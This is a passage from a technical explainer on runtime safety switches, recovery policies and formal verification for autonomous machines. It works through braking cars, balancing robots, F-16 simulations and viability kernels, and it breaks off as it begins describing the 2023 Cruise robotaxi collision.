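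| Simulated match | 53 of 56 | 33 of 35 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

With the simulated match, the weakest tug that made the robot fall was 52.7 N, just over the 50 N limit used in training. The rough ground wasn't part of the training. These are good results, but the sample is small. Two failures in 35 tugs are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 17%, even if we treat the tugs as independent random draws. Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading the comparison too finely, because they couldn't repeat the same tugs for each switch.

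One simulated match would prove safety only if the opponent always found the worst disturbance and the simulator were accurate. Hsu and colleagues avoid relying on the opponent by checking every disturbance within the limits. Their switch simulates the recovery policy with no disturbance to get a reference path, then computes a simple linear controller that steers the car back towards this path whenever something pushes it off. It also calculates a tube containing all the states that the car could reach under that controller. If the tube is clear of obstacles, the switch allows the primary policy's action. If a later check fails, the car uses the linear controller to follow the path that was already checked.

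The neural network only suggests the path, so a bad suggestion leads to an earlier takeover, as in Bastani's method. Hsu and colleagues prove that the car will stay safe for the length of the tube under any disturbance within its limits. Each successful check renews the guarantee. If no check succeeds before the tube ends, the neural recovery policy takes over without a guarantee. The guarantee has no time limit if the tube ends in a proven invariant set.

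Three switches were tested from 395 starting states in which the primary policy would have caused a violation. The car stayed safe in 94% of runs when the switch used the sign of the critic's value, 99% with a simulated match, and 100% with tubes covering 50 steps, or five seconds. A critic with a hand-tuned threshold also reached 100%. By the 3/*n* rule, 395 successes alone support only a failure rate below about 0.8%, so the tubes' advantage over the tuned critic comes from the theorem.

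The theorem requires a bound on the error from treating the car's dynamics as linear near the path. In the experiment, Hsu and colleagues allowed for this error by enlarging the disturbance limits by 5%, but the result is not proved unless that figure is justified.

Tubes can also make the switch too cautious. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the tubes in *ISAACS* caused about five times as many takeovers as an ideal switch would have. To avoid this, they chose simulated matches for the legged robot and accepted a weaker guarantee.

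### Keeping a checked plan in reserve

In the original Simplex architecture, somebody must verify the recovery policy in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, drop this requirement. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, which are physical machines under computer control.) Like model predictive shielding, their design tests a proposed action by looking at the recovery that would follow. It also stores the commands of the last recovery that passed, so it always has a checked plan in reserve. Each step works as follows:

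1. The primary policy proposes a command.
2. The recovery policy writes a plan that starts with this command and ends in a situation that will stay safe forever, such as a drone standing on the ground.
3. A checker simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, it replaces the stored one. If it is unsafe, or if the checker runs out of time, the old plan stays in place.
4. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the list. It repeats the last command indefinitely.

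The proof is again by induction. The system starts with a safe plan, and the checker replaces it only with another safe plan. After the system carries out the first command of a safe plan, the rest is still a safe plan from the new state. So the system always has a safe plan, whatever the primary and recovery policies do.

This guarantee covers the system, not the recovery policy. The proof would still hold if 99% of the plans the recovery policy produced were unsafe, but the primary policy would then rarely be allowed to act.

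Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle from evenly spaced points on its edge. The recovery policy was a set of neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. That system issues instructions for turning one aircraft away from another, and the researchers adapted it to larger groups. They had good reason not to trust it here, because an F-16 must roll before it can turn and the instructions are based on the assumption that turning starts at once.

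When the networks controlled three aircraft directly, two aircraft came within 175 feet of each other, although the safe distance was 500 feet. With Black-Box Simplex and a required distance of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. In the largest test, 15 aircraft with 240 state variables in total never came closer than 1,500.5 feet. They flew in something like a roundabout, although nobody had programmed a pattern for so many aircraft.

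The checker must confirm that a plan will stay safe after the simulation ends. For the F-16s, it requires that all aircraft are nearly level and that the distance between every pair has been growing for several seconds. If two aircraft fly straight at constant speed, the square of the distance between them is a quadratic function of time that opens upwards, so once the distance starts to grow it never shrinks again.

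The checker must also finish within the two seconds between decisions. Mehmood and colleagues report that their software simulates one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time on a laptop. If a single processor handles all 15 aircraft in turn, it runs less than four times faster than real time, so in two seconds it could simulate only about seven seconds of flight for each. Plans that need a longer simulation would time out, and the aircraft would keep following the stored plan. Putting the design into practice would require solving this, which parallel computing or faster code could do.

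A fixed list of commands also can't adjust to unexpected conditions. If a robot starts slightly faster than the checker's estimate, it drifts further from the planned path with every step. The checker can allow for this by calculating all the places the robot might reach. Mehmood and colleagues did this in about two milliseconds for seven simulated robots with 28 state variables in total, but those robots had linear dynamics. For the F-16s, the checker simulated a single path with no disturbance, so that guarantee assumes the model is exactly right. Hsu and colleagues' tubes stay narrower because the linear controller corrects deviations as they occur.

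### Verifying the network itself

A run-time check can show that a safe plan exists now, but it can't show in advance how often the recovery policy will find one. To know that a network works from every state in a region, engineers have to verify the network itself.

We can use the balancing robot from the discussion of Lyapunov functions as an example. Its tilt grows by 20% per step, and the controller removes 0.7 degrees for every degree of tilt. A small neural network can compute the same command with two neurons, each of which outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. One neuron receives the tilt *x* and the other −*x*. The command is 0.7 times the first output minus 0.7 times the second. We want to prove that a tilt between −2 and 2 degrees stays in that range.

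Bound propagation carries a range of values through the network one layer at a time. If *x* lies between −2 and 2, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 2, so the command lies between −1.4 and 1.4. The next tilt is 1.2*x* minus the command, which gives a range from −3.8 to 3.8, while the true range is −1 to 1. The computed range is wider because it includes combinations that can't occur, such as a large tilt to the right together with a command that pushes further right.

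Splitting the range solves the problem:

| Tilt now | Command | Bound on next tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.7 | −0.7 to 1.2 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.7 to 1.4 | −0.2 to 1.7 |

Tilts to the left give the same results with the signs reversed. Each of the four pieces leads to a tilt between −2 and 2, which completes the proof for infinitely many starting tilts.

Constraint solving instead searches for a counterexample, here a tilt within the range whose next value is outside it. The solver treats each neuron as either active or inactive. If the first is active and the second inactive, the next tilt is 0.5*x*, so a counterexample would need *x* above 4, which is outside the range. The opposite case rules out a counterexample in the same way. No counterexample exists, which proves the claim without splitting the range of tilts.

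The computation needed for both methods grows quickly. Splitting each of 12 state variables into four pieces produces about 17 million boxes, and 50 neurons with two possible settings each have about 10¹⁵ combinations. Real tools use tighter bounds and rule out many cases together, but the worst-case computation still grows exponentially.

Proving something about the network's output is also easier than proving that the whole system is safe. An open-loop property concerns a single decision, such as always telling an aircraft to turn left when another approaches from the right. A closed-loop property concerns what happens when the network acts repeatedly and each action changes its next input. Mehmood and colleagues note that researchers have proved open-loop properties of collision-avoidance networks like theirs, but these properties don't imply that the aircraft will avoid each other.

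The 240-variable F-16 example doesn't show how large a neural controller anyone can verify, because its checker follows one path from one state at a time, while a closed-loop proof about the network would have to cover every state in a region. Nguyen and colleagues report that grid methods for calculating the least restrictive safety filter stop at five or six state variables, but an accurate model of a flying drone needs 12 and a legged robot needs 30 to 50. Verifying a network doesn't require such a grid, but the number of boxes to check grows with the number of state variables in much the same way.

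Engineers can also train a second network as a certificate, for example a Lyapunov function, alongside the recovery policy. Training may leave states where the certificate's value doesn't fall as the proof requires, so it guarantees nothing until someone has verified it. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) proposes verifying the certificate while the system operates, covering only the period just ahead instead of the whole region in advance. This makes the verification problem smaller, but engineers no longer know before deployment whether the certificate will hold everywhere the system goes.

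## What happens to the guarantee when the model is wrong?

The proof about the braking car assumed that the brakes deliver 6 m/s², which makes 33.3 m enough to stop from 20 m/s. If the road is wet and allows only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m. A car that starts braking 33.3 m from the wall then hits it at √(400 − 2 × 4 × 33.3), or about 11.6 m/s. The proof's reasoning is still correct, but its guarantee doesn't apply on the wet road because its assumption about braking is false there.

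Even a small error matters. If the real braking is *b*, the car still has a share 1 − *b*/6 of its kinetic energy when it reaches the wall, and its speed depends on the square root of that share:

| Real braking | Distance needed from 20 m/s | Speed at the wall after braking from 33.3 m |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 33.3 m | 0 m/s |
| 5.94 m/s² (1% less) | 33.7 m | 2.0 m/s |
| 5.4 m/s² (10% less) | 37.0 m | 6.3 m/s |
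| 4 m/s² | 50 m | 11.5 m/s |
| 1 m/s² (ice) | 200 m | 18.3 m/s |

In the earlier example with a check every 0.1 seconds, the recovery policy took over with about half a metre to spare. That takeover fails if the brakes deliver less than about 5.9 m/s². A switch that leaves the primary policy in control for as long as the proof allows uses up the distance that could have compensated for an error in the model.

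### Proving safety for a range of models

Engineers can prove that the recovery policy works for every model within stated limits. If the braking might be anything from 4 to 8 m/s², the switch has to allow 50 m for stopping from 20 m/s. On a dry road it then acts almost 17 m earlier than necessary. Including ice would raise the distance to 200 m, and the switch would hardly ever let the primary policy drive at that speed.

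The equivalent for an invariant set is a robust invariant set, which the system never leaves under the recovery policy as long as disturbances stay within a limit. The balancing robot's controller halves the tilt at each step. If a disturbance can also change the tilt by up to *w* degrees per step, a tilt of 2 degrees becomes at most 1 + *w* degrees. The tilts between −2 and 2 degrees therefore remain an invariant set if *w* is at most 1.

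This robot also tolerates a large error in the model of its dynamics. In the model, an uncorrected tilt grows by 20% per step. If it actually grew by 70%, a tilt of 2 degrees would become 3.4, and the motor would remove 1.4 degrees, returning it to 2. The car could tolerate an error of less than 2% because it was already using almost all its braking, whereas the robot's motor has power to spare at 2 degrees.

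*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) models wheel slip by letting the real effect of a command differ from the chosen command by at most Δ. This limit is the new assumption. For the car on the wet road, Δ would have to be at least 2 m/s². Somebody has to get that number from measurements, and the proof doesn't cover roads that nobody measured.

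### Designing the backup for a damaged machine

A limit that was correct when engineers proved the design safe can also become wrong after something breaks. Simplex protects against faults in the primary policy's software, but engineers calculate its recoverable set for a machine in working order. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) gives the example of a cart that balances a pendulum. If damage to the wheels increases friction, the backup may no longer be able to stabilise the system from states that engineers certified as recoverable.

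They write the dynamics as

*ẋ* = *Ax* + *Bu* + *f*(*x*, *t*).

Here *ẋ* is the rate at which the state changes, *u* is the command, and *A* and *B* are known. The unknown function *f* represents everything else. It is small in a healthy machine and may grow after a fault.

An "uncertainty monitor" compares the machine's motion with the motion that *A* and *B* predict, then smooths the difference with a filter that removes fast oscillations. Wang and colleagues prove that the result equals the smoothed value of *f*, whatever commands the primary policy gives. If this value exceeds what a healthy machine could produce, the switch hands control to the recovery policy. It also does so when the state is about to leave the certified set, which is how it catches software faults.

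The recovery policy is a linear controller that subtracts the monitor's estimate of the disturbance from its command. This cancels the disturbance imperfectly because the estimate is smoothed, so the proof bounds how far the real machine can stray from an ideal one without disturbances. If that distance is at most ε, designers shrink the ideal machine's invariant set by ε and require every takeover to begin inside the smaller set.

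Wang and colleagues tested the design on a simulated model of an aircraft's pitch. In 5,000 runs they injected a fault that tripled the size of the disturbances, and the monitor detected it within 0.2 seconds in 99.9% of the runs. The monitor missed a different fault that oscillated 150 times per second, because the filter removed the signal. The switch would then not trigger until the aircraft reached the edge of the certified set. The theorem still covers that case, but recovery takes longer. With a filter that lets faster signals through, the monitor would detect the fault sooner, but the controller would be closer to instability.

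The theorem requires known limits on *f* before and after every fault, and a minimum time between faults. It also assumes that sensors and actuators never fail, which seems to exclude the wet road, because a wet road weakens the effect of a braking command much as a faulty actuator would. The theorem also puts no limit on the size of a command, but a car that is already braking as hard as the road allows cannot cancel a disturbance by braking harder.

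### Checking the model while the system runs

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, a method for detecting when a system has departed from the model in its safety proof. ModelPlex derives a test from the verified model and proves that the test is correct. The test checks whether the model allows the second of two successive measurements to follow the first. If the model allows this, the guarantee carries over to the new state.

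Mitsch and Platzer illustrate this with a quantity that can only grow under the model. A reading of 2 followed by 3 fits the model, but 2 followed by 1 does not. A Simplex switch checks whether the controller is keeping the system safe, whereas ModelPlex also checks whether the physical system behaves as modeled. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which verifies a set of distance-keeping rules for self-driving cars, describes ModelPlex as a way to settle whether the model represents real driving and whether the software follows the model, both of which a proof leaves open.

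If the test finds that the primary policy has chosen a bad command, the switch can replace it before it reaches the brakes, and Mitsch and Platzer prove that the system stays safe. But the test can detect a fault in the model only from motion that has already happened. Their second theorem is that the fallback would have kept the system safe if it had acted from the start of the step in which the motion departed from the model. The test detects the departure at the first measurement that could reveal it, which comes after the step has ended.

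For the car, that measurement comes far too late. While the primary policy drives gently, it never brakes harder than, say, 3 m/s², which both the wet and the dry road can supply, so no test based on the car's motion can distinguish the two roads. The recovery policy takes over 33.3 m from the wall and brakes fully. After 0.1 seconds, the speed has dropped by 0.4 m/s instead of 0.6 m/s, and the test detects a departure. The car is now 31.4 m from the wall, moving at 19.6 m/s, and needs 48 m to stop.

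Braking hard for a moment every few minutes would reveal the wet road in time, but only if the road ahead resembles the road just tested. Passengers would also have to put up with the braking.

### Learning the model and its uncertainty

Engineers can also let the system estimate its model error from data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, by Goodall and Belardinelli, uses a Gaussian process for each state variable to predict how much the variable will change in one time step, given the current state and action. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a normal distribution instead of a single value. The distribution widens as the state and action get farther from the recorded data.

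The switch uses these predictions in the same kind of check as Bastani's model predictive shielding:

1. It starts from the measured state, with a spread that represents sensor noise.
2. It predicts the distribution of states after the primary policy's proposed action, and then after each of up to *N* steps under the recovery policy. Uncertainty about one state carries over into the next, on top of the model's own uncertainty. The switch approximates every result with a normal distribution.
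3. It draws an ellipse around each distribution, (*x* − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(*x* − μ) ≤ *z*², where μ is the mean, Σ describes the spread, and a larger *z* makes the ellipse larger.
4. It allows the action if every ellipse lies within the safe states and the last one lies within the recovery policy's invariant set. Otherwise the recovery policy acts.

The model's uncertainty adds a safety margin that shrinks as data accumulate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car has little experience of hard braking, and its model predicts a deceleration of 6 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.5. With *z* = 3.72, the switch subtracts 3.72 standard deviations from the prediction, so it uses 4.1 m/s² and requires a stopping distance of 48.3 m. If more braking data reduce the standard deviation to 0.1, the switch uses 5.6 m/s² and requires 35.5 m.

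The designer sets a tolerance ε*ₜ* for the check at each time step. If the model is well calibrated, the chance of a violation over *T* steps is at most the sum of the tolerances. Calibration itself holds only with probability 1 − δ, so

P(violation) ≤ Σ ε*ₜ* + δ.

With a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 per step, the first term is 2% for a task of 200 steps and 10% for a task of 1,000. Goodall and Belardinelli leave out δ and list guaranteed safety probabilities of 0.98 and 0.90 for these tasks. (The caption of their results table gives a tolerance of 1 in 100,000, which doesn't match these figures.) Tolerances that shrink over time can keep the sum finite even if the system runs forever.

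Besides the ready-made linear recovery policy and invariant set, the theorem needs several assumptions in place of known dynamics:

- The dynamics are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in the state or action can change the next state only by a proportionate amount.
- The disturbances have known limits, and engineers know how noisy the sensors are.
- The real next state stays within a certain multiple of the model's predicted spread.
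- The true distributions are close enough to normal.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the last assumption with 5,000 sampled paths per task. On the tasks with obstacles, the samples failed a normality test at every step from the 12th to the 20th. They consider the deviations mostly negligible and note that their approximate sampling may have caused some of them. A test with 5,000 samples can detect very small deviations, but a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 depends on the extreme tails of the distribution, where small deviations in shape matter most and 5,000 samples contain almost no data.

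The ellipses may also be too small. The method takes *z* from the normal distribution of a single variable, which gives 3.72 for a tolerance of 1 in 10,000. With four state variables, an ellipse of that size leaves out about 0.8% of the distribution, or 80 times the tolerance. This is less serious if the safety limits are flat, like the sides of a box, because the chance of crossing any one side at a given step is still at most 1 in 10,000. But a strict bound would have to add up the chances for every side and every predicted step, of which there are up to *N*.

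The method had no violations at the end of training on any of ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each. It earned the highest reward of the perfectly safe methods on seven tasks, counting ties. Two standard learning methods that only penalise violations were less safe, and one of them had a safety rate of zero on four tasks. Model predictive shielding was also perfectly safe, but Goodall and Belardinelli gave it the exact equations and removed the noise.

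Violations occurred early in training, before the Gaussian processes had enough data. This matters for a real machine, which would also have to collect its first data and could have violations while doing so.

The experiments also used more knowledge of the dynamics than the theorem assumes. Goodall and Belardinelli calculated the recovery policies and most of the invariant sets from the simulators' own equations, so only the switch relied on a learned model. On a machine with unknown equations, the invariant set would be subject to the same model error as everything else.

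Their hardest task, making a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables hop forward, shows how much depends on that set. They built the robot's invariant set by enlarging an ellipse for as long as 256 simulated runs stayed inside it. Even 256 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 1.2%, at 95% confidence, so the set was tested but not proved invariant. The set was also so small that the switch overrode the primary policy at every step, and the robot stood upright for 1,000 steps without hopping.

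A Gaussian process could fail on the wet road without warning. Once engineers have fixed its settings, its predicted spread depends on which states and actions the data cover, not on what happened in them. A model with plenty of data about hard braking on dry roads would predict 6 m/s² on a wet one, with a small spread. The spread accounts for missing data about familiar physics but not for a change in the physics, which violates the calibration assumption.

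### Moving recovery policies from simulation to hardware

Running a simulator-trained policy on a real machine directly tests the effect of model error. Several recovery policies have passed this test without further training. In *HiFAR* (2025), a humanoid robot got up in all 40 trials, 20 from its back and 20 from its front, much as it had in simulation. The robot in *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) stood up in all 10 trials. At 95% confidence, these results are still consistent with failure rates of up to 7% and 26%, respectively.

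Success rates were lower on harder tasks. *UEREBot* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that dodges fast-moving obstacles. In 200 hardware trials, the robot scored between 64% and 75% on three measures of success, all lower than in simulation. The paper attributes the gap to noisy or missing measurements of the obstacles and to ground contact that was more complex than in simulation.

*Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* (2026) tested robots that must back away when the ground gives way. On average, the new policy succeeded in more than four of five trials in three kinds of collapse, and did worst in the fourth, in which the robot slips. Two alternatives used a separate estimator to trigger the retreat, much as a switch does. One failed in most trials of each kind of collapse, and the other almost always failed in two kinds.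 The trigger may therefore have caused more of these failures than the retreat itself.

Comparing simulated and real success rates is difficult because the tests usually differ. He and colleagues' running robot, for example, succeeded more often in real runs than in simulated ones, but the simulated courses were random and crowded with obstacles. The pavement robot in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction* is a clearer case because its one-step switch prevented every violation in simulation but not on the physical robot. Researchers also have little reason to publish a policy that never worked on hardware, so published success rates are probably higher than typical.

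### Does model error hurt the recovery policy more?

Ordinary operation rarely produces data about the states where a recovery policy acts. For example, thousands of hours of uneventful driving in the gently driven car wouldn't show whether the road allows 4 or 6 m/s². The recovery policy's success depends on that limit, even though the primary policy can operate without this information.

Models can also break down in those states. According to *Robust Recovery Controller for a Quadrupedal Robot using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the simplified models that engineers use to control a legged robot's walking are no longer valid once the robot has fallen. Sensors may fail too. In *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained a small drone to take off again after landing in any position, including upside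 down. Its downward-facing distance and motion sensors are good enough for normal hovering, but they can stop giving valid readings while the drone is inverted or turning fast. Conventional methods of estimating the drone's state then degrade or fail completely.

A late takeover also leaves less room for error in the model. At full power, the balancing robot's motor removes 1.4 degrees of tilt per step. If an uncorrected tilt grows by a fraction *r* per step, the motor can reduce a tilt of *x* degrees only if *rx* is less than 1.4. At a tilt of 1 degree, the robot can recover even if *r* is 1.3. At 3 degrees, *r* has to be below 0.47. The same motor and the same model error can therefore lead to recovery or a fall, depending on when the switch acts.

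On the other hand, a simple manoeuvre may depend on very few parameters. Whether full braking stops the car in time depends on its speed, its distance from the wall, and the braking that the road allows. A primary policy that overtakes in traffic also depends on how the car steers and accelerates and what other drivers will do. Engineers need only a lower limit on braking, because stronger braking than expected doesn't endanger the stop. They can find this limit with a few tests on the worst roads where they intend to allow the car.

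Hardware results give this side some support. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) reports policies for ordinary walking and for getting up after a fall, trained in the same simulator and run on the same kind of four-legged robot. Both worked on the real robot without further training, on uneven ground and under moderate pushes. The paper gives no success rates that could show a smaller difference between them. In the humanoid experiment with 10 successes in 10 trials, the robot's joints began to oscillate after it had stood up, and the researchers had to intervene. They attributed the oscillation to a mismatch between real and simulated joint damping. The robot could still get up despite that error, but the error disrupted standing still, which is supposedly the easier task.

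To handle the missing sensor readings, Zhao and colleagues made the simulated sensors fail during fast motion. They also added delays and noise, and gave the policy a memory so that it could infer its motion from earlier readings. The policy then worked on the real drone without further training, including in wind and with extra weight.

The evidence doesn't support a general rule that model error hurts recovery policies more than the policies they back up. A robot that fails to get up from the floor can usually try again, but the car gets one attempt and is already braking as hard as it can. How much error a recovery policy tolerates depends mostly on how much control authority is left when it takes over, which the switch determines. Engineers can measure this tolerance by starting a simulator from real takeover states and lowering the friction step by step until the recovery policy fails.

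## What if no recovery exists from the state reached?

A car is approaching a broken-down van on an open road at 20 m/s. The car's recovery policy brakes at 6 m/s², so it needs 33.3 m to stop. If the policy takes control 25 m from the van, the car crashes. The policy is defective, because a better one would have swerved and avoided the crash. If it takes control at 10 m, no policy could prevent the crash, and the fault lies with whatever brought the car to that point.

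Now suppose the recovery policy swerves in time, but the van's driver is kneeling on the verge and the car's software cannot represent people. The policy swerves as designed and hits him. The designers have to add people to the model before any policy can do better.

A count of failed takeovers mixes these failures together, although only the crash from 25 m calls for a new recovery policy.

### The states from which something would work

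Let the car's tyres provide 6 m/s² of acceleration in any direction, and suppose it must move 2 m sideways to clear the van. A pure swerve takes 0.82 seconds at any speed, so the distance it needs grows in proportion to speed, whereas braking distance grows with the square of speed:

| Speed | Full braking | Pure swerve | Best possible manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.1 m | 4.1 m | 2.1 m |
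| 10 m/s | 8.3 m | 8.2 m | 7.6 m |
| 20 m/s | 33.3 m | 16.3 m | 16.1 m |
| 30 m/s | 75.0 m | 24.5 m | 24.3 m |

The last column marks the edge of the viability kernel. Aubin (2011), in *Viability and Capturability*, describes this as the set of starting states from which at least one possible path stays within the allowed states forever. Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin, in *Viability Kernel Approximation*, write it as

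Viab(*K*) = {*x* ∈ *K* | ∃*u*, ∀*t* ≥ 0, φ(*t*, *x*, *u*) ∈ *K*}.

Here *K* is the set of states that are not violations, *u* is a sequence of commands over time, and φ(*t*, *x*, *u*) is the state that those commands produce at time *t*, starting from *x*. A policy's recoverable set is always part of the viability kernel, because the policy supplies one suitable *u*. A policy that only brakes is defective between 16.1 m and 33.3 m at 20 m/s, but at 5 m/s it is as good as any policy can be.

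Roboticists usually describe the states outside the kernel. Fraichard and Asama define such a state in *Inevitable collision states* (2004) as one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever the robot does next. LaValle notes in *The region of inevitable collision* that this region is little larger than the obstacles at low speeds but grows dramatically with speed.

Aubin also defines an invariance kernel, the states from which every possible path stays within the allowed set. A car that cannot reach the van, perhaps because a barrier stands between them, is in this kernel and needs no recovery policy. The choice of recovery policy therefore matters only in states that are in the viability kernel but not in the invariance kernel.

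If wind or other disturbances also act on the system, the recovery policy has to succeed against all of them. The value function in *ISAACS* describes the stricter kernel of states from which this is possible, so the 10.4% failure rate of Hsu and colleagues' simulated car directly measures the defects of their recovery policy.

Few systems are small enough for such an exact comparison. Martin (2016), in *Computing viability kernel with patterns*, mentions a common shortcut in robotics of trying a fixed set of evasive manoeuvres, such as braking or driving in circles. If one works, the state is viable, but if all of them fail, another manoeuvre might still have worked. A switch can safely treat such a state as unrecoverable, though it may then act too early. But an investigator who did the same after a crash might excuse a bad recovery policy. Martin's diagrams have a separate label for states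 whose status is unknown.

Li and colleagues faced the same problem when they dropped scenarios from which their reference policies rarely recovered. This kept policies from losing points for unrecoverable states, but it may also have removed states that a better policy could have handled.

The viability kernel can also change when engineers replace continuous time with discrete steps. Aubin's example is a quantity *x* that grows at the rate *rx*(1 − *x*). In continuous time, growth stops as *x* approaches 1, so *x* never leaves the range from 0 to 1. In the discrete version, the next value is *rx*(1 − *x*), so if *r* is 5, a start at 0.5 leads to 1.25, which is outside the range. For *r* above 4, the kernel shrinks from the whole range to a fractal set of scattered points. Aubin adds that a proper approximation with ever smaller time steps avoids this under suitable conditions.

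### Dead ends

Avoiding violations forever is sometimes too weak a requirement. A Mars rover at the bottom of a crater may be undamaged and still unable to leave. A stronger requirement is that at least one path from the current state reaches a target without leaving the allowed set on the way. Aubin calls the set of states that meet this requirement a capture basin.

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually discuss this question using Markov decision processes, which are models that list the possible states and actions and give the probability of each next state for every state and action. A dead end is a state from which no policy can reach the target. If each action has one certain outcome, a computer can find all the dead ends by working backwards from the target. It marks the target, then marks every state with an action that leads to a marked state, and repeats the second step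 until there is nothing left to mark. The unmarked states are the dead ends. A similar calculation works if outcomes are random but their probabilities are known.

The problem is much harder if the probabilities themselves are uncertain. Suppose the rover's operators are 90% confident that the crater's soil is firm enough to climb. A planner that treats this as a 90% chance of success per attempt will calculate a 99.9% chance of getting out within three attempts. But the soil is the same on every attempt, so there is a 10% chance that the rover never gets out.

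Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, study how a system can explore when it could reach a state it can't recover from. Earlier exploration methods offered strong guarantees but tended to assume ergodicity, roughly that the system can always get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel object that most physical systems would break before they had explored much. They require a safe policy to preserve the ability to return, rather than assuming the system always has it.

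They prove that restricting exploration to the full set of policies guaranteed safe in this sense is NP-hard. No known method solves every problem of this kind in a time that grows moderately with its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Their practical algorithm searches only a subset of the safe policies, so it keeps the guarantee but may miss the best way to explore. In experiments that included Martian terrain, it still explored better than classical methods.

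Avoiding states from which no recovery exists requires some prior knowledge of the dynamics. For example, a rover with no prior information about soil cannot safely test whether it can get out of a crater, because it would have to drive in and might get stuck.

### How a safe system can end up in a doomed state

The induction proof for a recovery policy and its switch shows that the system never enters a state it can't recover from, but only if two conditions hold. The first is that the system starts in a recoverable state. If someone turns on the protection when the car is 10 m from the van and moving at 20 m/s, the car is already in an unrecoverable state, so the proof guarantees nothing even though each later step is valid.

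The other condition is that the model includes every event that can change which states are recoverable. Suppose the road ahead is clear, and then a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked lorry 10 m away. The car can no longer recover, although the switch never allowed an action that the model classed as unsafe.

Engineers can add the pedestrian to the model by assuming that someone may step out at any moment. The car must then be able to stop before it reaches the lorry's front corner. With immediate braking at 6 m/s², its speed can be at most 11 m/s when it is 10 m from the corner, 6 m/s at 3 m and 2.4 m/s at half a metre. Applying this rule strictly would bring traffic on a street of parked vehicles almost to a halt.

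If other road users may do anything at all, no state is safe forever, because a lorry can ram even a parked car. The viability kernel is then empty. A useful proof must therefore assume limits on what other people do, and the chance that someone exceeds those limits becomes part of *u*, the probability that the system leaves the recoverable set before the switch acts. Some designers require only that the robot has stopped by the time an unavoidable collision happens.

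### When two states look the same

The viability kernel contains a state if some sequence of commands would keep the system safe from there, even if no one could know which commands those are.

The car from the discussion of model error needs 33.3 m to stop from 20 m/s on a dry road and 50 m on a wet one. If it is 51 m from a wall, another tenth of a second at this speed brings it to 49 m, where it can still stop in time on a dry road but will hit the wall on a wet one. If the car has been driving gently, its motion so far can't be used to tell which road it is on.

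Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft paper, prove a limit on every switch in this position. Their theorem uses three numbers:

- α is the probability that the switch allows something unsafe when the road is wet.
- β is the probability that it refuses to let the car carry on when the road is dry.
- δ measures how well the available observations distinguish the two roads. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that any event in the observations has on one road and on the other. It is 0 if the roads look identical and 1 if the switch can always tell them apart.

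The theorem is

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

On the dry road, the switch lets the car continue with probability 1 − β. On the wet road, it does so with probability at most α. The decision depends only on the observations, so these two probabilities can differ by at most δ, which gives 1 − β − α ≤ δ.

If wet and dry roads look identical to the switch, and it lets the car carry on in 99% of dry cases, it will also let the car carry on in 99% of wet ones. Wan and colleagues note that control theorists already knew a yes-or-no version of this result: a controller can't meet a requirement if situations it can't tell apart demand conflicting decisions. Wan and colleagues add error rates and cover observations that help a little in telling the situations apart.

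For example, suppose a road sensor reports "dry" 90% of the time on a dry road and 30% of the time on a wet one (invented numbers). Then δ is 0.6, so α + β must be at least 0.4. A switch that follows the sensor has α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, which add up to exactly 0.4.

However, a pair of error rates can satisfy the inequality and still be unachievable. With α = 0.01, the theorem allows a β as low as 0.39. But to let the car carry on in only 1% of wet cases, this switch must ignore 29 of every 30 "dry" reports, so it refuses in 97% of dry cases.

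More observations can help. If the sensor takes ten independent readings and the switch lets the car continue when at least seven are "dry", α is about 1.1% and β about 1.3%. But if a shadow on the road causes one wrong reading, it will probably make all ten wrong. Wan and colleagues show, for a standard type of noisy sensor, that no amount of data helps if the difference between the two states never affects the measurements.

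They describe three ways to operate safely without resolving the ambiguity:

- Engineers can rule out the dangerous state in advance, for instance by using the car only inside a dry warehouse.
- The switch can allow only actions that are safe in both states. For the car, this means treating every road as wet, as in the proofs that cover a range of models.
- If no proposed action is safe in both states, the switch can hand control to the recovery policy.

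The last option works for the car because braking from 51 m succeeds on both roads. Wan and colleagues assume that engineers have certified the recovery policy separately, and their theorem applies to the switch. But the same argument can be turned on the recovery policy. After a collision, a car may be standing on a railway crossing, where it has to move, or a person may be trapped underneath it, in which case it must not. Let *f*₁ and *f*₂ be the recovery policy's failure rates in these two states. Moving is right in one state and wrong in the other, so by the same steps

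*f*₁ + *f*₂ ≥ 1 − δ.

If the sensors can't distinguish the two states, every policy that relies on them fails at least half the time in one of those states. No such policy can be trusted in both, even though both states are in the viability kernel. Engineers would have to improve the sensors or keep the car off railway crossings.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi, which had nobody on board, hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath.

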